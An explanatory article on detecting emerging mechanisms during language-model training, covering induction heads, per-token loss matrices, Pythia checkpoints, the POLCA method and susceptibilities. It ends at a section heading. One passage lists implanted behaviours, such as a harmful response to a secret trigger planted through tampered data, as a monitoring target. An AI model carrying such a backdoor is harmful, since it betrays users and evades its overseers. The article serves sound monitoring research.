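# Watching a language model's training for early signs of unexpected mechanisms

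## What it means to watch a model while it trains

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. After billions of tokens, the model has abilities that no engineer specified, such as translation or arithmetic. Developers mostly discover these abilities by testing the model at intervals during training or at the end. Some researchers hope to learn more, and sooner, by measuring the training process itself.

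The most basic measurement is the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a perfect prediction. At each training step, the software takes a batch of text, averages the loss over its tokens, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Developers follow this average during a run by plotting it as a loss curve. The software also periodically saves a copy of all the parameters to disk, called a checkpoint. Engineers can use checkpoints to restart a run after a crash, and researchers can use them to measure things that nobody recorded at the time.

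Commercial models are trained in several stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the text and trains the model to predict the next token across a huge general collection. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a human rater or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Most of the evidence on early warning comes from pretraining, where the loss measures the same thing throughout.

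### An example: the induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions "the Dursleys" twice, and the model splits the name into several tokens, the last two being "urs" and "leys". When a model with an induction circuit reaches the second "urs", it gives "leys" a high probability because "leys" followed "urs" before. The circuit uses two attention heads, which are units within a layer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of the first "leys" now carries the record "came after urs". The head in the later layer, called the induction head, matches the second "urs" against those records, attends to the first "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. The same procedure works on random strings of tokens, so the circuit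 is a general copying rule and doesn't need a stored table of word pairs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed this circuit through the training of 34 models at Anthropic. They measured how much a model gains from extra context mainly by how much lower its loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The gain was under 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was 1 or 2 percent of the way into training. The ordinary loss curve also had a bump in this window, where the loss temporarily fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models, which have no second layer to use the first layer's output, showed no bump and no induction heads.

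The loss fell on some tokens and rose on others. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, it dropped sharply on the final piece of a repeated "Dursleys". It rose on the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, and the model now predicted "Dursley" again.

It is less certain how much of the gain from context the circuit explains. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models, much of the gain disappeared, which is good causal evidence. For the large models, they had correlations from only about 15 points in time. The circuit also doesn't always last. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured a 70-million-parameter model's induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training, so monitoring that ends once a behaviour has appeared can miss its decline.

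Olsson and colleagues noted that a harmful behaviour might appear as abruptly as copying did. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) built on this idea by proposing a research programme in which researchers detect when a network's structure changes during training, locate the change in the weights, and work out how it fits with the existing structure. The programme's tools come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that treats learning as a series of jumps between different kinds of solution.

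### Forecast, detection and discovery afterwards

A reader of that proposal asked whether one could see an algorithm in the network before the jump. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, replied that training and test performance lag behind such transitions and that other measures seem to move earlier. He did not know whether they move early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form. People use "early warning" to mean several quite different answers to that question.

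A forecast comes before the behaviour exists. It can even come before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads begin to form:

steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference, and predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives roughly 390 steps. Howe found that the change occurred between steps 512 and 1,000 in public models trained with those settings. The formula's estimate is therefore too early, but it is still useful for a run of 143,000 steps.

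The formula gives the same number for every run with the same settings, but real runs vary with their random starting values. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their starting values, and they learned to copy after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head formed first in every model, and an alarm on that head went off a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy, about 15 percent of the run. This is a single-author preprint on two-layer models and an artificial language, so it deserves caution, but it is one of the few studies that score a warning as a forecast.

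Detection happens while the behaviour is forming. Howe also tried an alarm on the training loss, with the threshold picked in hindsight to give it the best chance. It ranked the 30 runs from early to late exactly as well as the alarm on the previous-token head, but its median lead was 50 steps, which Howe calls a "nowcast". A strong correlation between signal and event therefore doesn't prove that the signal gives advance notice.

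Forecasting and detection can overlap. A previous-token head is half of the induction circuit, so an alarm on it detects a half-built mechanism and forecasts a behaviour. It makes sense to call an alarm a forecast if it comes before the behaviour, because the behaviour is what a developer would want to prevent.

Discovery afterwards means that researchers examine saved checkpoints once the run is over and work out when a change took place. Most of the published evidence, including the 2022 induction study, comes from this kind of work. It can show that a trace was there, but not whether anyone would have noticed it at the time, among thousands of other curves and without knowing what was coming. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive stages of progress in the study of training, which are predicting a property of a model, intervening in a run that is going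 wrong, and designing training to reliably give the desired result. Discovery afterwards comes too late for an intervention in the same run, though it may improve the next one.

### Lead time

Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the first appearance of the behaviour in ordinary tests. It is negative if the alarm comes after the behaviour. The step numbers below are invented.

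| Step | What happens | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | An alarm on the previous-token head goes off | 2,000 |
| 5,900 | An alarm on the training loss goes off | 100 |
| 6,000 | The model passes a copying test for the first time | reference point |
| 6,500 | An alarm on some slower signal goes off | −500 |
| 20,000 | Training is over; researchers study the checkpoints and date the first sign of change to step 4,000 | −14,000 |

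The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A curve that starts to bend at step 4,000 in a plot made afterwards counts as 2,000 steps of warning only if a rule chosen in advance would have raised the alarm at that step.

The spacing of checkpoints also affects how far a signal appears to lead a behaviour. Suppose researchers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If the signal moves at step 3,990 and the behaviour appears at step 4,010, they will first show up at the 4,000 and 5,000 checkpoints, so a lead of 20 steps will look like 1,000. If the signal moves at step 4,010 and the behaviour appears at step 4,990, both will first show up at the 5,000 checkpoint, and researchers will miss a lead of 980 steps.

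Lead also depends on how first appearance is defined. Howe initially used the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a late outlier in one run made that definition unusable. He replaced it with a fixed threshold of at least a 2-nat advantage on repeated text, which in his own training runs had to be met at two evaluations in a row.

A warning's lead in steps means little without the length of the run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports on small models that grok, meaning they fit their training examples long before they succeed on new ones. A geometric signal preceded this success in 11 of 13 runs. On the same task, the signal gave about 900 steps of warning at the fastest learning rate, or 53 percent of a wait of about 1,700 steps, and more than 110,000 steps at the slowest, or 97 percent of a wait of about 115,000. Twelve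 of the 13 runs eventually grokked, so they are poor evidence of how often the signal would give a false alarm.

### What "unanticipated" demands

A signal can warn of something nobody was looking for only if it works without a test written for that behaviour. The forecasts above don't meet this condition. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to a score that measures induction heads, and Howe's alarm monitors a head that researchers had already identified as half of the circuit. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

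The 2022 study comes closer in one respect, because the bump in the loss could be seen without knowing about induction. A researcher who sorted tokens by how much their loss had changed would have found repeated phrases at both ends of the list and might have guessed that the model was learning to copy. But copying is unusually easy to detect because nearly all text contains repetition. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve. Seeing that effect requires measuring the loss on texts that contain arithmetic, and choosing those texts means guessing what the model might learn. Other signals, such as susceptibilities, which measure how strongly parts of the network respond to small changes in the data, still depend on a choice of data but don't need a score for a particular skill.

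Hoogland and colleagues listed ways their programme could fail, and two of them apply directly to alarms. Most of the important structure might form gradually, with no distinct event to detect. Or transitions might happen almost constantly somewhere in the network, with no good way to decide which ones deserve attention. Induction heads cannot settle whether either is true, because researchers chose them as an example for being abrupt and large.

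Monitoring has three targets: capabilities, memorized text and implanted behaviours. A capability is something the model becomes able to do on new inputs, such as copying a phrase or adding two numbers. Memorized text is training data that the model can reproduce word for word, which matters most when the text is private. An implanted behaviour is one that somebody has added by tampering with the training data, such as a harmful response to a secret trigger phrase.

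### The Pythia checkpoints

Much of the evidence comes from one family of public models, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The open research group EleutherAI released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same version of the data received the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order. The published code reconstructs the exact batch at every step, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model processed in between.

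Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one of the untrained network, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so from step 1,000 onward neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Even the denser early checkpoints are too far apart to track the induction circuit closely as it forms. In the five runs that Howe examined (three sizes, up to 410 million parameters), the induction score was still close to zero at step 512, and the circuit was in place by step 1,000. The previous-token head had already begun to form by step 512, so we can tell that it started before the circuit but not how long before.

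*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes an enlarged suite that starts at 14 million parameters and includes nine training runs from different random seeds. This partly answers Howe's complaint that public suites offer only one run for each configuration, but it does not fill the gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only family with checkpoints early enough to study the circuit. However, Howe later found the halfway state, in which the previous-token head is present but copying is still weak or absent, in two generations of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

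In a suite with many model sizes, a cheap small run might also help predict what will happen in an expensive large one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that abilities on its tasks tend to develop at the same number of tokens whatever the size of the model. But the original Pythia paper found that after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so their training runs would not have predicted it.

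Pythia's largest model is small by current standards, but outsiders have few alternatives. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that even companies that grant some internal access rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

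## Per-token loss: what is recorded and what the average hides

Training software normally keeps only the average loss of each batch. A developer could also store the loss on each token, but these losses would not form a curve for any one token, because pretraining usually goes through each text only once. The tokens at step 4,000 come from different documents than the tokens at step 5,000, so a difference in loss may come from the documents rather than a change in the model. Researchers can follow the model's prediction of one token only by running the same text through the model repeatedly during training.

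### Recording losses on a probe set

To record per-token loss, the researchers use a probe set, a fixed collection of texts that they keep out of training. If the model trained on these texts, its loss on them might fall only because it had memorized them. The researchers run each checkpoint over every text without updating the parameters and store the loss on each token. The result is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each checkpoint. The same word in two sentences has two rows, because the model's prediction depends on the context.

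Here is a tiny matrix with invented losses, in nats:

| Token | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a repeated name | 6.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New name where an old one seemed likely | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| "the" after "in" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Last digit of a sum | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000 this model learns to copy, which lowers its loss on the repeated name and raises it on the new one. It never learns to add. Its loss on the answer digit is 2.3 nats, the same as guessing at random among ten digits.

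Real matrices are much larger. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen recorded a million rows and 222 columns for each of five training runs. The rows are tokens, ten from each of 100,000 held-out passages. The columns are checkpoints, which were 100 steps apart at the start of a run and 25,000 steps apart at the end, because models change fastest early on. Loss is in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

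The size of the probe set limits how rare a skill it can reveal. In a random sample of a million tokens, a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 will affect about 100 rows. A skill that matters for one token in a million will affect one row on average, with a 37 percent chance of affecting none. Adding texts on rare subjects helps only with subjects that somebody has thought to include.

Batch losses do have the advantage of covering all the training data, including odd documents that no probe set contains. A high loss shows that the model predicted a document badly when it came up, but not whether the model learned it afterwards.

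### How a change disappears in the average

Suppose a model learns something that affects one token in a thousand, and its loss on each of those tokens falls by 3 nats. The probability it gives the right token rises about twentyfold, for example from 4 to 80 percent. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 nats, for example from 2.5 to 2.497.

A fall of that size is hard to see in the training loss. If the losses of individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats (an assumed figure), the average over one of Pythia's batches of 2.1 million tokens would vary by about 0.002 nats just because each batch contains different text. The real variation would be larger, because tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard to predict together. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise, but the developer then has to separate the small fall from the general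 decline in the loss over the same steps.

On a probe set the text is the same each time, so its variation drops out of the comparison. In a matrix with a million rows, about 1,000 rows would fall by 3 nats, and a researcher could find many of them by sorting rows by the size of the change. One such row would prove little, because the losses on single tokens fluctuate a good deal between checkpoints. A thousand rows that fall together and have something recognizable in common are much better evidence. (How large and how well coordinated the falls should be before they trigger an alarm is a separate problem.)

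Changes in per-token loss can also leave the average unchanged. If the loss rises by 3 nats on another 0.1 percent of tokens at the same time, the two changes cancel out and the average stays at 2.5.

### What the first large recordings found

Such opposing movements are common. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26 percent of the held-out tokens. It stayed low on 51 percent, which the model already predicted well because of its general pretraining, and stayed high on 11 percent. On the other 12 percent, roughly 38,000 tokens, the loss rose even though the overall loss was falling.

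Chang and colleagues found sudden rises and falls in the loss of individual tokens that recurred across five runs with different random starting values and different orders of training text. The median token's loss curve in one run was closer to its own curve in a second run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. This comparison uses the whole curve, including its height, so it doesn't prove that the sudden changes came at the same step. The tokens' "age of acquisition", the point where a token's loss has fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum, gives more direct evidence about timing, with a correlation of 0.84 between runs.

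Because the order of the texts differed, a sudden fall in loss that recurs at the same stage is unlikely to come from a document the model has just processed. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn some things only after others. If so, a fall in loss on one group of tokens could warn of a fall on another. They left the question of which skills depend on which to later work. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports some support from tests of whole tasks. Composite tasks mostly emerged after their component tasks, and the order of emergence was similar across models.

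Much of this learning is unremarkable. A token's frequency in the training data explained 76 percent of the variation in its age of acquisition. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They could explain up to 98 percent of the variance in word-level behaviour from a word's frequency, the short word sequences it belongs to, and how close its meaning is to the context. A monitor could use these quantities to predict ordinary learning and concentrate on the tokens that depart from the prediction. The unexplained variance might contain the interesting cases, but it would also contain most of the noise.

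A falling loss is also an imperfect sign of learning. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same loss on a token by different internal strategies, such as relying on word frequency at one stage and on reasoning at another. A mechanism could therefore change without changing the token's loss curve.

### A smooth curve made of steps

A language model's overall loss usually follows a power law during training. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, regularly enough that developers can extrapolate it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that this smooth decline is the sum of many separate steps, each a fairly sudden fall in the loss on one token. The lead authors worked at the Chinese internet company Xiaohongshu, and their experiments are much larger than most academic experiments on the subject.

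They describe each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from one plateau to another:

loss at step a ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here ℓ_post is the loss on the final plateau and Δ is the size of the fall. The learning time τ is the step at the middle of the fall, and λ sets how sharp the fall is. The fit allows a negative Δ for tokens whose loss rises.

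A hypothetical token with ℓ_post = 0.5, Δ = 3, τ = 40,000 and λ = 0.001 per step starts with a loss of 3.5 nats. Its loss is still 3.1 at step 38,000, then falls to 2.0 at step 40,000 and 0.9 at step 42,000. The middle 80 percent of the fall takes about 4,400 steps. Before and after that, the token contributes almost nothing to the decline in average loss.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including mathematics, books, papers and code. They recorded per-token losses on a fixed validation set across checkpoints and fitted a sigmoid to each token's losses. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss.

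They then separated the shape of the falls from their timing. The speed at which a token's loss falls, plotted against training steps, forms a hump centred on τ, and they call this hump a learning pulse. They sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, aligned the centres of the pulses, and found nearly the same shape in every group. The shape also hardly differed across seven categories of text, such as general web pages, mathematics and code. The median fall in each category was within 5 percent of the overall median of 0.815 nats. Sharpness varied more, from 16 percent below its overall median to 14 percent above it.

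Learning times, by contrast, were spread very unevenly. The model learned a large share of tokens early and progressively fewer as training continued, with a long tail that roughly followed a power law. On average, it learned tokens from books, papers and general web text first and code last. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the decline of the overall loss by placing a copy of the average pulse at each token's learning time and adding up the copies. The rebuilt curve closely matched the real one. In a check on models with 19 million parameters, using different data and tokenizers, the same method accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the speed of the decline.

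If learning times are spread like this, a burst of drops in loss on related tokens should be easier to notice late in training than early, because the loss is changing on fewer other tokens by then.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two sweeps and found the same pattern in both. In one, they trained 50 models of 290 million parameters on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. In the other, they trained 60 models, ranging from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each. However, "learning time" in these sweeps means the amount of data or the model size at which a token becomes predictable, so they provide little evidence about when the change happens within a single run. The 6-billion-parameter model was also trained on only a thirtieth as much data as the main run.

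### How far to trust the steps

The good match with the overall loss is weaker evidence for sudden learning than it seems, because many kinds of curve, fitted separately to each token, would add up to roughly the right total. The similarity of the pulses may also come partly from the method, since aligning thousands of noisy falls at their fitted centres and averaging them tends to give a smooth hump. The published examples of individual tokens show clear steps, but Wang and colleagues picked examples with a strong signal.

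Wang and colleagues had rejected the idea that single tokens follow power laws, but *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found that power laws fitted a substantial fraction of the per-token loss curves of OLMo-2 models well. The individual curves were varied and often noisy, with "no obvious shared parametric form". This matters for monitoring because a sharp step in a token's loss shows when something changed, and a power-law improvement has no such point. Both may be right about some tokens, so anyone monitoring training should probably not assume that every token has a learning time.

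The overall power law also has a rival explanation. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) shows that the standard way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, combined with the standard loss function, can make the loss fall as a power law even when the data contains no power law. This weakens the claim that the spread of learning times causes the smooth curve, but it doesn't rule out sudden falls in loss on particular tokens.

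The evidence on repeatability is more limited than the rest. Wang and colleagues trained the main model two more times from different random seeds and found that the loss on tokens fell at similar times in all three runs, but they show this only for example tokens. The correlation of 0.87 they report in the order of learning comes from a separate experiment, in which two small models learned arithmetic problems from different mixtures of easy and hard examples. It covers the 5,955 of 10,000 test problems that both models learned during the recorded period, and the agreement was weaker for problems learned later. The five runs of Chang and colleagues are better evidence of agreement across seeds on real text, though the models were small.

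### Using learning times to change the data

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning times can help select training data. They trained a reference model with 290 million parameters, saved checkpoints, and estimated the learning times of a billion tokens of candidate training text. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the high-ranked samples and fewer of the low-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original data.

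Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the reference run's learning times contained information about which text would help at that stage. But no one could compute the ranking until the reference run had passed through the target interval.

In one arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues resumed training for 10,000 steps after replacing the answers in 5 percent of the data with random wrong ones. The validation loss was almost the same as with correct data when the wrong answers belonged to problems the reference model had never learned, but it rose when they belonged to problems the reference model had learned early, because the model forgot some of what it knew. So a model can train on a sizeable amount of bad data without a visible effect on the validation loss, at least for a while.

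### Hindsight and forecast

A sigmoid fitted to a complete curve gives a date for the fall, but only after the fall. Early on, the data say very little about how large it will be. Consider again the token that will fall by 3 nats around step 40,000, and compare it with a token of the same sharpness that will fall by only 0.3 nats around step 37,700. At step 35,000 both have fallen by about 0.02 nats, and their curves up to that point are nearly identical. The mathematical reason is that the early part of a sigmoid is close to an exponential:

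fall so far ≈ Δe^(λ(a − τ))

A large fall in loss that is far off can give the same values as a small one that is near. In practice, 0.02 nats would also be too small to distinguish from the noise in a single token's loss.

A monitor could still detect a fall in loss halfway through. Averaging the loss over a group of related tokens would help it detect the fall earlier, because averaging reduces noise. But the group has to be known beforehand, and the obvious way to find it is to look for tokens whose losses fell together, which can only be done after the fall.

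Wang and colleagues did make a forecast in a separate experiment, using a different curve and unit. They fitted a power law to each text sample's loss, extrapolated it, and used the predicted further decline to estimate how much the model could still gain from the sample. They trained a 290-million-parameter model from scratch on 5 billion tokens and, after the first 1,000 steps, kept shifting the data towards the samples with the most predicted gain. The model reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as with the ordinary data.

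The forecast was good enough to choose useful data, but predicting a new behaviour is a higher standard. A power law declines smoothly, so it cannot predict a sudden change. A sample's loss is also an average over many tokens, so it still dilutes a change in a few of them, though less than the overall loss does. Wang and colleagues fitted the sample curves offline, and they suggest doing this once and reusing the results for repeated runs on the same pool of text. They did not report how well the method predicts the rest of a run from that run's own early losses. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* comes closer to this, since it models how the test loss at each position in a sequence develops as training continues. That loss is again a smooth quantity, and developers might use the predictions to choose training settings.

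### Splitting the loss on a single token

Even the loss on one token can hide changes, because predicting a token may require several skills. To predict the tens digit of the answer in 457 + 268 = 725, the model has to add 5 and 6 and carry a 1 from the units. If it learns these two skills at different times, the token's loss curve will mix them.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate such changes. It treats the model's parameters as a position in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each stretch of training moves the model through this space, and POLCA splits the movement into parts along chosen perpendicular directions, much as a walk can be split into a distance north and a distance east. For each token and each direction it estimates:

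change in loss ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Another term corrects for the curvature of the loss. Summing these changes over training gives a separate curve for each token in each direction.

The parts can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose the model moves 0.1 units in each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −20 in one and +19 in the other. The first movement lowers the loss by 2.0 nats and the second raises it by 1.9, so the ordinary loss falls by only 0.1 even though each movement has a large effect on this token. Changes with the same sign can also be hard to see, because several abrupt changes at different times add up to a gradual one.

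A model with millions of parameters has millions of directions, so the choice of which to use matters. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply, which are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At regular intervals, they compute the sharpest direction perpendicular to those they already have. They then group tokens whose curves in a given direction have similar shapes, assuming that tokens that change together depend on the same skill. Nobody has to name a skill in advance, which makes the method attractive for finding unanticipated ones.

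### What POLCA found

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits and computed 50 directions. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them well by position (thousands, hundreds, tens or units), but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best of these groups, 51 percent of digits involved a carry, which is close to chance because two random digits add up to ten or more 45 percent of the time. In the best POLCA group, 97 percent of digits involved a carry, and the group contained about 74 percent of the relevant carry digits that POLCA had assigned to a group.

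They also counted "hidden breakthroughs", meaning groups whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened out. None of the groups based on ordinary loss qualified, compared with 35.5 percent of the groups based on POLCA.

POLCA had some advantages in this comparison. It produced groups for each of many directions, and the researchers reported the best one, while the ordinary loss had a single grouping. They had also tuned the grouping settings on the arithmetic task. But the gap between 51 and 97 percent is large. With random directions, the best group still had 90 percent carries, so splitting the loss in almost any way helps to find this skill. Only 3 percent of the random-direction groups had hidden breakthroughs, which suggests that well-chosen directions are needed to find the late changes.

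For the second test they trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, they dropped four in which the average loss rose over training. In 22 of the other 26, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, when the loss fell on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them), it rose on similar noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. Here the opposing changes are in two different groups of tokens, so they partly cancel in the average over the text. Groups based on ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

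These results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones because there is no known right answer to check them against. A program labelled the groups by parts of speech, and the researchers then refined the labels by reading the most typical examples. They note that this method would miss skills that grammar doesn't describe, which probably include most of those a developer would worry about.

### Could POLCA run during training?

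POLCA could not be used in its present form to monitor the training of a large model. Recording a token's loss takes one pass through the network, but POLCA also needs the slope of the loss for every token it follows, as well as curvature calculations. It also needs frequent checkpoints, because its estimate is accurate only for small changes in the model's weights. The Wikipedia experiment measured the model every 200 steps and the arithmetic experiment at least every 20, while public checkpoints for most of a Pythia run are 1,000 steps apart. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the curvature calculation and the frequency of checkpoints as the two main obstacles to using the method on larger models.

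Even if it required less computation, the analysis would still depend on the finished run. It keeps a direction only if the average loss along it fell between the first checkpoint and the last. For each direction, it also discards the tokens whose loss rose, which were nearly half of all tokens in the arithmetic test, and groups the rest by their complete loss curves. Researchers can use a direction computed at step 3,000 to find a change at step 1,500, but they could not have used it at the time.

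A live version would have to fix its directions at some point in the run, follow them only from then on, and group tokens by incomplete curves. It should probably also keep the tokens whose loss rises, because a developer would want to know about them. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test such a version, so it is unclear how many of the hidden breakthroughs it would find.

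## Susceptibilities: how parts of the network respond to the data

The loss on a token shows how well the model predicts it, but not which part of the network the prediction depends on, so a change of mechanism can fail to show up in a record of losses. A susceptibility might reveal such a change. It estimates how strongly one component's contribution to the loss would respond if one token in one context had slightly more weight in the data. The component is usually an attention head. Most of the work on susceptibilities comes from Timaeus, a research group that includes Hoogland and Murfet, who helped propose developmental interpretability in 2023.

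### How tightly the data pin down a model

Susceptibilities build on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data pin down the parameters near a trained model. Imagine all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within some small tolerance ε of the trained model's loss. As the tolerance shrinks, so does this region, and the LLC says how fast:

volume of the region ≈ constant × ε^LLC

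The exact law can include a logarithmic factor. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) expresses the same law in terms of information. The LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

If a model has a single parameter w and its loss rises as w², a tolerance of 0.01 allows w to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.005 allows −0.071 to 0.071. Halving the tolerance shrinks the range by a factor of 0.71, which is half a bit, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so the range shrinks only by a factor of 0.84 and the LLC is 1/4. If w has no effect on the loss, the LLC is zero. A model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2 if the loss rises as the square of each one. Neural networks can have a much lower LLC because many changes to their weights either do nothing or cancel each other out.

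Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers explore it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler starts at a checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise:

new u = u − (η/2) × (nβ × slope of the loss + γ × u) + √η × noise

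Here u is the displacement of the parameters from the checkpoint and η is the step size. The factor nβ sets the weight on the loss, and γ sets the strength of the pull back toward the checkpoint. Each parameter setting the sampler visits is a draw. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss from the checkpoint to the draws.

Researchers have used changes in the LLC over training to mark stages of learning. Susceptibilities identify the tokens and components involved, which a single number for the whole model doesn't do.

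### From draws to a susceptibility

In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues let the sampler change the weights of one component at a time and hold the rest of the network at its trained values. At each draw they record the rise in the overall loss and the loss on the chosen token relative to the overall loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. Here is an invented example with three draws, in nats:

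| Draw | Rise in overall loss | Token's loss minus overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

(0.05 + 0.14 + 0.27) / 3 − 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.013

So the susceptibility is about −0.013.

A covariance can measure the response to a change in the data because giving the token more weight would make parameter settings that predict it badly less probable. In the example, the draw that predicts the token worst also has the largest rise in overall loss. Giving that draw less weight lowers the average rise below 0.2, so the response is negative. The susceptibility is the rate of this response, divided by nβ. Researchers can therefore estimate it from draws on the original data, without retraining anything. Because the average rise is the component's LLC up to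 a constant factor, a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC would change as the data shifted towards the token.

Baker and colleagues use a slightly different estimator, which takes the average in the last column from a second set of draws in which all the weights vary. If that average were 0.75 instead of 0.7, the susceptibility would be about −0.003, so using the second set of draws can change the estimate a good deal.

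### Reading the sign

Baker and colleagues standardize each head's values across tokens before interpreting them. A negative value means that disturbances to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable. The researchers say that such a head "expresses" the token, and that a head with a positive value "suppresses" it, perhaps by predicting something else.

A positive susceptibility can mean just that the head matters less for this token than for most, so "suppress" can be too strong a word. Suppose the last column of the table read 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, for a head whose values average zero over all tokens. The susceptibility would then be about +0.003. But the overall loss rises by 0.1 from each draw to the next, so the token's own loss would still rise by 0.05. Disturbing the head would make the token harder to predict, but less so than the average token.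 Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between the sign of a susceptibility and the usual definition of suppression, which uses a component's direct effect on the model's output.

A token's susceptibility depends on its context. For one first-layer head, the token "to" in scientific papers has a positive susceptibility when it is an English word and a negative one when it is part of a typesetting command. Susceptibilities are also almost uncorrelated with per-token losses, so they contain something the losses don't, though it could be noise. The way to rule out noise is to look in the susceptibilities for structure that researchers have already found by other means.

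### A known circuit, seen late and seen forming

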